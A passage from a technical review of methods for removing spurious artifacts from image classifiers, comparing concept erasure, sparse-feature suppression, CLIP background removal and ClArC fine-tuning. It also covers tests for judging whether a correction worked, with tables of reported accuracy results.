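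In practice, nonlinear classifiers have detected features after erasure left linear classifiers near chance. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear SVM's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image representations from four networks and tested detection across 85 combinations of facial attributes and tasks. On new images, linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small nonlinear networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

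These tests train a new network to find the remaining information, whereas a corrected classifier keeps its old head. That head may not respond to what remains, but LEACE doesn't guarantee this. In VGG16, erasing the feature before the three fully connected layers guarantees equal averages only until the first rectifier. Erasing it just before the last linear layer extends the guarantee to the class scores, at least for the data used to fit the erasure.

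*Shielded Representations* (2023) goes further by training a nonlinear detector and moving each sample according to the detector's gradient there. If f(a) is the detector's logit, one step gives

a − f(a)∇f(a) / ‖∇f(a)‖².

For a linear detector, this is an ordinary projection onto its decision boundary, but for a nonlinear one the direction varies from sample to sample. No such method can guarantee that every nonlinear detector will fail to recover the feature, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that achieving this without destroying other information is intractable in general.

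### Preserving the task

LEACE minimises the change to the activations regardless of how that change affects the head. Holstege and colleagues' projection, whose results for stereotypes and factual gender appeared earlier, makes the covariance between the activations and the unwanted feature zero while leaving the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged. The 2025 paper calls this projection SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE.

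Holstege and colleagues argue that linearly available information about the task lies along its covariance with the activations, so a correction should preserve that covariance before it minimises the overall change. For one artifact and one binary task, the corrected activation is again a − p qᵀ(a − μ). If y is the covariance of the activations with the task label, q must now satisfy both qᵀp = 1 and qᵀy = 0. The second condition keeps the correction from treating a difference along y as the artifact. The two conditions cannot both hold if p and y are parallel, and q must be long if they are nearly parallel. In two dimensions, if p has length 1 and the angle between p and y is 10 degrees, q has length 5.8, so a deviation from μ along q causes a correction 5.8 times as large.

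The experiments show both the benefit and the distortion. The table adds LEACE and two more language models to the earlier comparison and gives the factor for the factual gender score. Ideally, a correction should leave that score unchanged.

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
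| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three corrections reduced the influence of stereotypes by similar amounts. SPLINCE stayed closest to the original factor in Llama 3. In both Llama 2 models, LEACE was closer and SPLINCE exaggerated the valid feature, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that a fixed head will use it in the same way.

Holstege and colleagues apply the method to the pixels of face photographs to remove smiles and preserve glasses. The exaggeration is visible in the results, because the method tends to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. They also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

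#### When erasing the artifact reverses the shortcut

When an artifact occurs mostly in one class, erasing it from the whole dataset can turn it into evidence against that class. Suppose that 90% of artifact samples and 10% of clean samples belong to class A, and that a linear head scores class A samples 1 and class B samples 0, with or without the artifact. Artifact samples then average 0.9 and clean samples 0.1. LEACE makes these averages equal. If the classes stay one point apart in both groups, artifact samples must now score 0.8 points lower than clean samples of the same class.

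He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the artifact and the task label are correlated, no correction can equalise the averages both over the whole dataset and within each class while keeping a linear task signal. SPLINCE keeps the task signal by design, so this limit applies to it.

An alternative, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to the differences within each class. It removes up to two directions for a binary task and needs no class labels at prediction time.

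They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

| Comparison | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
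| Collapsed lung, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung with tube, against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung without tube, against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis (linear detector) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis (best detector) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Without erasure, a tube made a collapsed lung easier for the classifier to recognise, but after LEACE it made the condition much harder to recognise. TC-LEACE made a collapsed lung similarly easy to recognise with or without a tube, and it made the tube about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

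He and colleagues trained new linear classifiers after each erasure, so these AUCs do not predict a fixed head's accuracy. But the requirement of equal averages applies to any linear head, fixed or retrained. TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong correlation, and most of the 85 facial combinations were weakly correlated. Across all 85, its gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE.

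### Suppressing learned features

A direction assumes that one vector describes the artifact in every image. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations, instead rewrites them as

a ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where the dⱼ are thousands of learned dictionary vectors and only a few of the coefficients zⱼ are nonzero for any input. If feature j represents a ruler, subtracting zⱼdⱼ removes it. An image in which the feature is inactive has zⱼ = 0 and stays unchanged, so the method has a condition built in. That protection depends on the feature responding to rulers and little else.

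When a feature responds to several things, reducing it partially can be safer than removing it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate how likely each value x of a feature is under every concept. The target concept's share of the total is

π(x) = f_target(x) / Σ f_k(x),

where f_k is the density of the feature's values under concept k. They replace x by (1 − π(x))x if x lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept, and otherwise leave it alone. If the density at x = 4 is 0.3 for the target and 0.1 for the only other concept, π is 0.75 and the value falls to 1.

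One study compared interventions on sparse features with interventions on ordinary neurons in two language models. An intervention counted as more selective if it lowered accuracy more on the target concept relative to the other concepts. Sparse features were more selective in 38 of 40 comparisons with partial reduction, but in only 19 of 40 with complete removal, so using sparse features gave no advantage by itself. It is an open question whether this carries over to image classifiers.

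### Removing backgrounds from CLIP

The direct tests on images mostly use CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text to vectors in a shared space. It can classify an image without a trained head (zero-shot) by choosing the class whose description has the vector most similar to the image's.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) decompose the 512 numbers that CLIP produces for an image into 50 concepts. They first find the main directions of variation, then rotate them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. They use text descriptions to help identify the concepts that represent backgrounds, and rebuild each image's vector without those concepts. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 concepts, which compresses them but keeps the backgrounds, gave only 39.0%, so nearly all of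 the gain came from removing the backgrounds. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and most of that came from the compression.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train transcoders, sparse dictionaries that approximate the calculations of CLIP's layers. They list the features that matter for images with land backgrounds and those that matter for images with water backgrounds. They assume that features on both lists describe birds and that features on only one describe backgrounds, and they set the background features to their average values. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Setting the same number of randomly chosen active features to their averages lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of features matters a great deal. They report no results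 for birds on water, where the correction might have lowered accuracy.

Researchers can also use the same dictionaries to search for shortcuts, by looking for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it. For an ImageNet classifier, this search linked graffiti to freight cars and bird feeders to hummingbirds. Chen and colleagues believe they are the first to look for such correlations without domain knowledge. However, *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) cites a 2025 conference paper by Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues that already dealt with detecting and mitigating shortcuts in transformers without supervision.

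In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) edit CLIP's weights, but without training. Each of CLIP's attention heads, which pass information between parts of the image, has a matrix that determines what it passes on. They decompose this matrix into Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, use a language model to find the output directions vᵢ that represent backgrounds, and set their strengths σᵢ to zero. This is equivalent to projecting those directions out of the head's output with zero as the reference point, so an operator could get the same effect with the weights fixed.

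| Method | Model and classifier | Worst group | All images | Edits weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept removal (Zhao and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 38.1% → 60.7% | 84.8% → 89.6% | No |
| Transcoder features (Chen and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32, trained linear head | 48% → 71% (waterbirds on land) | Not reported | No |
| SpLiCE, removal of concepts named by words (tested by Chen and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32, trained linear head | 48% → 60% (waterbirds on land) | Not reported | No |
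| Switching off whole attention heads (tested by Gentile and colleagues) | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 47.9% → 68.0% | 73.5% → 81.8% | No |
| Removing directions within heads (Gentile and colleagues) | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 47.9% → 70.6% | 73.5% → 82.7% | Yes |

The best method in each of the three papers gained about 23 percentage points in the worst group, but the models, classifiers and starting points differed, so the methods can't be ranked reliably. All the corrected figures are below the 75.8% that Wang and Lu's networks, which were fine-tuned on Waterbirds, reached without correction.

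## When fixed weights are not enough: comparison with fine-tuning

A correction with fixed weights can stop the head from using the artifact, but it cannot make the head rely on valid features that it barely used before. For a linear head, projection changes the effective weights only along v. If the artifact made a valid feature unnecessary during training and the head gave that feature little weight, it still has little weight after the correction. Anders and colleagues therefore say that projection suppresses an artifact, whereas unlearning one requires the weights to adapt.

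### When the old boundary is already right

Suppose a head receives two activations. The valid one, a₁, is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The other, a₂, is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 otherwise, so v = (0, 1). A positive logit means class A.

In the first case, half of class A and none of class B has the artifact. The head needs a₁ to separate the clean half of class A from class B, so training might produce the logit a₁ + 2a₂. In the second case, 98% of class A and 2% of class B has the artifact. The artifact alone classifies 98% of the samples correctly, so training might stop at 0.2a₁ + 2a₂ − 1. The table gives the logits before and after projection.

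| Sample | First head: before → after | Second head: before → after | Second head, reference value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A with artifact | 3 → 1 | 1.2 → −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Class A, clean | 1 → 1 | −0.8 → −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Class B with artifact | 1 → −1 | 0.8 → −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Class B, clean | −1 → −1 | −1.2 → −1.2 | −0.2 |

The first head's boundary is already right for clean samples. Projection moves the artifact samples to where that boundary classifies them correctly, which fixes the head's only error. The second head's boundary is wrong for clean samples too, and projecting to the clean value of 0 makes the head assign every sample to class B.

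Moving the reference value to 0.5, halfway between the two states, repairs the second head without training, but leaves the logits only 0.2 away from the boundary. If other activations add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 31% of samples end up on the wrong side. Fine-tuning could raise the weight on a₁ from 0.2 to 1, which would reduce this share to 0.6% if the variation stayed the same. Changing the reference value can't do this because it shifts every logit by the same amount. If the weight on a₁ were zero, projection would give all four samples the same logit.

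Fine-tuning the head works only if the extractor supplies a₁. It also carries a risk that fixed weights avoid, because a head that continues training on the same biased data can learn to use any traces of the artifact that the projection leaves in other directions. Something similar happened in the LEACE experiment on biographies, where refitting the classifier widened the gap between women and men again.

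### Adding the artifact to every class

A-ClArC fine-tunes the network on data in which the artifact no longer reliably indicates a class. During training, it adds the artifact to each sample with probability p, regardless of class. Suppose two classes are equally common and the artifact originally occurs in 20% of class A and never in class B. With p = 0.5, it occurs in 60% of class A and 50% of class B, so only about 55% of the samples with the artifact belong to class A, down from 100%. Using the artifact then does little to help the head classify samples.

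The researchers can add the artifact to the pixels or to the activations. To add it to the pixels, they cut it out of an image and blend it into others, which changes each pixel value x to (1 − α)x + αs, where s is the artifact's value and α is its opacity. To add it to the activations, they use the projection formula with the average of the artifact samples as the reference point. They then train only the layers after the chosen one.

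Anders and colleagues first tested the pixel version on the coloured digits. When they tinted every test image, the accuracy of some of the original networks fell to about 10%. After fine-tuning with tinted examples of all digits, every network did almost as well on the tinted images as on the ordinary test set, where accuracy was about 99%.

The ImageNet experiments compared each A-ClArC network with a control trained for the same ten epochs (passes through the training data) on unmodified images. Both were then tested with the artifact inserted into every validation image. The jigsaw pattern made the control's accuracy collapse, while the A-ClArC network recovered to about 50%. A-ClArC also clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. It made little difference for a small corner watermark or for rounded image corners, but these had hardly affected the control.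 Accuracy on the original images did not visibly fall in any of these tests.

The activation version beat its control on all four artifacts tested, but this is weaker evidence because training and testing added the same vector. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied less on the jigsaw pattern, the mountain bike border and the mannequin head. The network continued to rely on parts of the coloured pattern on ocarinas, apparently because the vector did not represent that artifact well enough.

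### Penalising the gradient along the artifact direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, leaves the data alone and changes the training objective. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L_class + λ(∇ₐ[m·g(a)]·v)².

Here g(a) is the vector of class scores, m is a vector with one entry per class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how the scores respond to small changes in the activations, and its dot product with v measures how they respond to a small increase in the artifact. The extractor again stays frozen.

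For a linear head with one logit, the gradient is w and the penalty is λ(wᵀv)². The penalty is zero when wᵀv = 0, a condition that projection meets in one step. Unlike projection, fine-tuning also adjusts the other weights through the classification loss. In the second case above, the penalty would push the artifact's weight of 2 towards zero, while the classification loss would raise the weight of 0.2 on the valid activation and correct the threshold. The guarantee is weaker for a nonlinear head because the gradient describes only small changes. The scores can be flat around each training sample and still respond to the artifact's full shift.

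Dreyer and colleagues give each entry of the vector m a random sign for every sample, so that opposite effects don't always cancel out. Suppose that moving along v raises one class score by 2 and lowers another by 2. With m = (1, 1), the two effects add up to zero, so the penalty is zero. With random signs, the squared sum is 0 half of the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8, the sum of the two squared effects.

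Setting m to 1 for one class and 0 for the others corrects only that class. The researchers tested this on ImageNet networks that treated a timestamp as evidence for "tench", a fish. They selected the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", and measured accuracy on clean images. In VGG16, projection and A-ClArC both lowered accuracy on these classes considerably. RR-ClArC preserved it when applied only to "tench", but caused similar losses when applied to all classes. In ResNet18, projection raised accuracy on these classes. The researchers attribute this gain to the way projection adds the artifact direction to samples with below-average values along it, which can help classes that depend on related features.

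### Projection against fine-tuning on four datasets

Dreyer and colleagues compared the three ClArC methods on four artifacts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a hidden message in skin images, the timestamp in ImageNet, and shirt collars in CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair. They fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, including the uncorrected one. For projection, they fine-tuned without any correction and then projected without further training, so the comparison measures projection with fixed weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then artifact accuracy, in percent.

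| Data and network | None | Projection | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, VGG16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| X-rays, ResNet18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC 2019, VGG16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
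| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
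| CelebA, ResNet18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

Averaged over the twelve rows, projection raised artifact accuracy by 3 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 11. A-ClArC raised artifact accuracy by 11 points and RR-ClArC by 19, and each lowered clean accuracy by about 2. Projection's results were uneven. In VGG16 it matched RR-ClArC on the X-rays and on ImageNet without any corrective training, but it lowered artifact accuracy in four of the twelve rows. Both fine-tuning methods raised artifact accuracy in all twelve.

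Entanglement is a more likely cause of the worst failures than an outdated boundary. In the skin images, projection reduced EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%, even though the hidden message occurred only in melanomas, which is the favourable case for a frozen head. Fine-tuning can limit damage from entanglement because the head can learn to compensate with other activations.

The comparison somewhat favours RR-ClArC, because the researchers chose its λ on validation data from values between 50 and 10¹², but always projected after the last convolutional layer. Some of the projections might have worked at a better layer. RR-ClArC also depends on this tuning, since artifact accuracy rises with λ up to a point and then falls.

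In VGG16 on ImageNet, projection and RR-ClArC both reached 62.6% accuracy on images with a timestamp, but RR-ClArC reduced the network's reliance on the timestamp more. Artifact relevance fell from 19.6% to 15.9% with projection and to 8.7% with RR-ClArC. The network may still have detected the timestamp along directions that the projection left in place.

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method, penalises the gradient with respect to the pixels in the artifact's region. In the same study, it helped with timestamps and collars. But brightness covers the whole X-ray, so RRR had no separate region to penalise, and VGG16's artifact accuracy stayed at 49.8%. RR-ClArC needs no outline of the artifact, and it increased VGG16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

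### The 2026 reproduction

Delzer and Bender fine-tuned their networks after inserting the projection, so their results do not measure projection with fixed weights. They allowed up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning and it never took more than 25, but it could still change much of the network. On their simplest images, projection worked best after the first convolutional layer, so fine-tuning could change almost all the layers.

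They used five datasets, each with two classes and one artifact:

- Squares: generated images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the artifact.
- CelebA Smiling: faces with an added watermark, whose opacity is the artifact.
- CelebA Blond: faces in which the person's gender is the artifact.
- Camelyon17: tissue with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts.
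- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of maturity, with their size as the artifact.

The first four datasets each had a symmetric and an asymmetric version, so there were nine settings including Follicles. In the symmetric version, the artifact appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other, as in the second case above. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, which is close to the first case. These eight settings each had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. Follicles had 1,205 training images, with 93 in the smallest group.

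The researchers trained a ResNet18 for each setting and compared five corrections. Besides projection and RR-ClArC, they tested three other forms of retraining:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many images from each group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
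- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates slightly edited images that change the network's prediction. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The table gives average-group accuracy in percent, using the true artifact labels for every method that needs them.

| Setting | None | Projection + fine-tuning | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
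|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
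| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

Of the three methods, only projection with fine-tuning improved results in all nine settings. RR-ClArC and CFKD both failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, but projection with fine-tuning trailed them in the other eight settings. Its gains ranged from 0.9 points on asymmetric Blond to 27.5 on symmetric Squares. It also raised worst-group accuracy in every setting, but sometimes left it very low. On asymmetric Smiling, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.0% to 14.3%, compared with 65.4% for RR-ClArC and 84.4% for CFKD.

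On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network's predictions followed the background and hardly depended on the small square. Projecting out the background's influence with the weights fixed would have left the scores nearly constant, and a constant prediction gives an average-group accuracy of 50%. CFKD reached 94.5% by retraining only the last layer, so the extractor must already have represented the square's brightness, but the original last layer did not use it.

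DFR retrained the same layer and reached only 52.1%. It used 32 of the original training images, which the network had already memorised and classified perfectly, so the loss was too small to change the weights much. Fine-tuning needs informative examples as well as trainable weights. CFKD had an advantage here because its teacher was a second network the researchers had trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the edited images.

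#### When the artifact labels are missing or wrong

All these corrections except CFKD require labels showing which training images contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. They could not recover usable labels in four of the nine settings: asymmetric Smiling, both versions of Blond, and symmetric Camelyon17. (One sentence in their paper names symmetric Smiling instead of asymmetric, but their tables give results for the symmetric version.) In Blond, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them.

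Even in the other five settings, automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot. The table shows how average-group accuracy changed when they replaced the true labels with labels from these clusters. The second column gives the lowest label accuracy of any group.

| Setting | Lowest label accuracy | No correction | Projection + fine-tuning: true → SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC: true → SpRAy labels |
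|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 51.1 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 68.1 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 51.3 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 75.4 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 63.4% | 72.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Projection still improved all five settings and now beat RR-ClArC in three of them. On Follicles, RR-ClArC did worse than no correction at all.

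Wrong labels cannot explain every change, since projection lost nine points on asymmetric Squares, where the labels were almost perfect. Outside Follicles, each minority group had only two validation images, so choosing the best configuration was partly luck. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. Even on Follicles, the SVM direction that scored best in validation reached 76.6% on the test set, while the pattern direction with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

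This uncertainty is a greater problem for RR-ClArC, whose results varied drastically with small changes to its settings. It also sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, while fine-tuning after projection usually took one or two minutes. With fixed weights, an operator doesn't have to choose a penalty strength or number of epochs, but still has to select the layer and the direction, often from the same few images.

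## Testing a corrected classifier

A corrected classifier should give the same prediction for an image with and without the artifact, and stay accurate on clean images. Checking this takes several tests, all on images not used to fit the direction, choose the layer or train a detector.

### Five tests in order

The tester first sorts ordinary images by class and by whether they contain the artifact. For each group, the tester records the number of images, the accuracy before and after the correction, and the classes the network predicts. The predicted classes matter because a network that puts every image in one class can still score 100% in some groups.

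Overall accuracy on these images can fall when the correction works, as in the invented skin-lesion results, because the artifact usually indicates the correct class in data that share the training bias. A classifier can get almost all of its accuracy on such data from the artifact. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) gives an extreme example with pictures of digits whose texture always matched the digit in training. Classifiers trained on ten fixed representations of these pictures averaged 98.7% accuracy on test images with matching textures and 0.5% on images with conflicting ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

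The second test inserts the artifact into clean images of every class and counts how many predictions change. Inserting a neutral object of the same size at the same spot shows how many would have changed only because something covered part of the image. The tester should insert artifacts that were not used to fit v. Bareeva and colleagues used pasted reflections both to fit v and to build the poisoned test set, so their results are stronger evidence about pasted reflections than about real ones. If the correction is conditional, the tester should also count how often the detector finds the inserted artifact.

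The third test removes real artifacts from images, for example by inpainting. If the correction works, removing the artifact should hardly change the prediction. This test needs a control, because any edit can disturb a network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares each mask with masks of equal area elsewhere in the image. In one experiment, the researchers trained two small classifiers on the same frozen network to recognise chainsaws, one from the wood and the other from the saw. Masking the wood lowered the first classifier's chainsaw score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. Masking the saw lowered the second classifier's score by about 63%.

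A variant keeps the artifact and removes everything else. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses test images that show only a coloured patch, a background or a colour cast, with the rest filled with the dataset's average colours. A classifier that ignores the artifact should do no better than chance on these images. When the artifact is the background, the paper also fills in the hole left by the object, because its outline would reveal the class. These images are unlike anything in the training data, so this variant is best used as a supplement.

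The fourth test replaces v with many random directions, keeping the layer and the reference point the same. Every random vector must have length 1, since wrong lengths may explain why random directions did so much damage in the coloured-digit experiment. If v improves artifact accuracy more than each of 100 random directions does, luck alone would produce that result about once in 101 attempts. But this test is easy to pass, because a random direction among hundreds of activations usually carries very little information. A stricter control is to shuffle the artifact labels and refit the direction, many times over. The resulting directions tend to lie where the activations vary most, so projecting them out does more damage than projecting out random ones.

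The last test measures accuracy on images for which the feature is valid. If the classifier has many classes, the tester can insert the artifact, find the classes whose scores rise, and measure their accuracy on clean images. A skin classifier may have no such class, but some of its clean images will resemble the artifact, as pale skin resembles a reflection. The tester should therefore also measure accuracy separately on the clean images with the highest and lowest values of vᵀa. Accuracy on these images can fall sharply even if average clean accuracy hardly changes.

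### Adding and removing the same vector

Some evaluations add the artifact to the activations instead of the image. Anders and colleagues define a network's sensitivity to an artifact as the average of

‖f(h₊(x)) − f(x)‖

over clean samples, where h₊ is a fitted function that adds the artifact. This measures sensitivity to whatever h₊ adds. If the fitted direction is wrong, so is the measurement.

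Testing the correction in this way is even less informative, because the projection removes anything added along v, whether or not v represents the artifact. Suppose a head computes the logit a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ − 2 and predicts class A when it is positive. The artifact raises a₂ by 1, but the fitted direction v is wrongly (0, 0, 1). All clean samples have a₃ = 0, so the projection sets a₃ to 0.

| Class-B sample | Activations | Logit before projection | Logit after projection |
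|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| With 2v added | (0.5, 0.2, 2) | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| With the real artifact | (0.5, 1.2, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding the vector v changes the prediction to class A, and the projection fully restores the original prediction. The real artifact also changes the prediction to class A, but the prediction stays there after the projection. Recovery from an added vector therefore confirms only that the code implements the formula. The tester has to put the artifact into the image to find out whether v represents the artifact.

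### Artifact relevance and accuracy

Artifact relevance can fall without any gain in accuracy, as it did in the VGG16 backdoor experiment. Accuracy can also differ widely between two corrections that leave nearly the same artifact relevance. On skin images with pasted reflections, artifact relevance in ResNet18 was 19.0% when Bareeva and colleagues projected every sample and 19.1% when they used the class condition, but accuracy was 14 points higher with the class condition.

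Artifact relevance is a share of the whole heatmap. If the artifact still receives 5 units of attribution but the total rises from 20 to 40, its relevance halves. Bareeva and colleagues also use absolute values, so evidence for a class counts the same as evidence against it. A correction could lower artifact relevance without fixing any predictions if it turned the artifact from strong evidence for one wrong class into weaker evidence for another.

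The same caution applies to other explanation methods. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests them on classifiers trained with a cue injected at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. It measures reliance on the cue as the gap in accuracy between clean images and images with the cue. The importance its own method gave to real concepts correlated strongly with this gap, at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of three variants of another method, PCBM, tracked the gap reliably on both datasets.

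### What a network represents and what it uses

A correction may have worked even if a newly trained classifier can still detect the artifact afterward, because the fixed head may not use what the new classifier detects.

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, studied this difference by comparing a network trained with a shortcut and one trained without it. They used automated concept discovery to find visual patterns in the biased network that might carry the shortcut. These patterns predicted the class in biased data but stopped predicting it when the data changed. The researchers then used the same example images to define the patterns in the unbiased network, where the patterns were still distinct and confined to particular parts of the image. The patterns predicted the class again when the researchers restored the bias in the data, although this network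 had never learned from it. To test reliance, the researchers weakened the image regions that carried the shortcut, which changed how much the predictions depended on it.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how misleading a detector can be. They trained a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019 images without a microscope artifact, then inserted the artifact into the images used to examine the network. As they raised the artifact's correlation with melanoma in those images from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear detector's score for it rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The network was the same throughout and could not have learned to rely on the artifact, so the score rose because of the correlation in the images.

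Their alternative, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. In the last two layers of this network, the artifact explained less than 1%. In ten networks trained with the artifact in 0% to 90% of melanoma images, the share it explained at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. Early layers represented the artifact whether or not the network had learned to use it, so detecting it there is weak evidence that the network relies on it. ICON is linear, so it can miss an artifact that the network represents nonlinearly.

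A detector's failure to read information also does not prove that the network ignores it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten rectangles. They replaced the activations for one part of an image with those from an image with a different number of rectangles, and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of a single rectangle could change the count from 1 to 2, although a linear detector read the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the detector was over 90% accurate, but replacing the activations had no effect.

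*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Changing activations along one direction had a far stronger effect than along any of 100 random directions of the same length. But that direction distinguished two types of task with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for the random directions.

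*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that interventions can also mislead, because they can miss a cause when several causes are each sufficient for the same result. Suppose that an artifact raises two activations from 0 to 1 and the head uses the larger of the two. Setting just one activation to 0 doesn't change the head's output, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Setting both to 0 removes the artifact's effect. A projection that leaves artifact accuracy unchanged may therefore have removed only one of several routes by which the artifact affects the prediction. Inserting the artifact into the image activates all of these routes at once, so this test should carry more weight than any test of a single direction.

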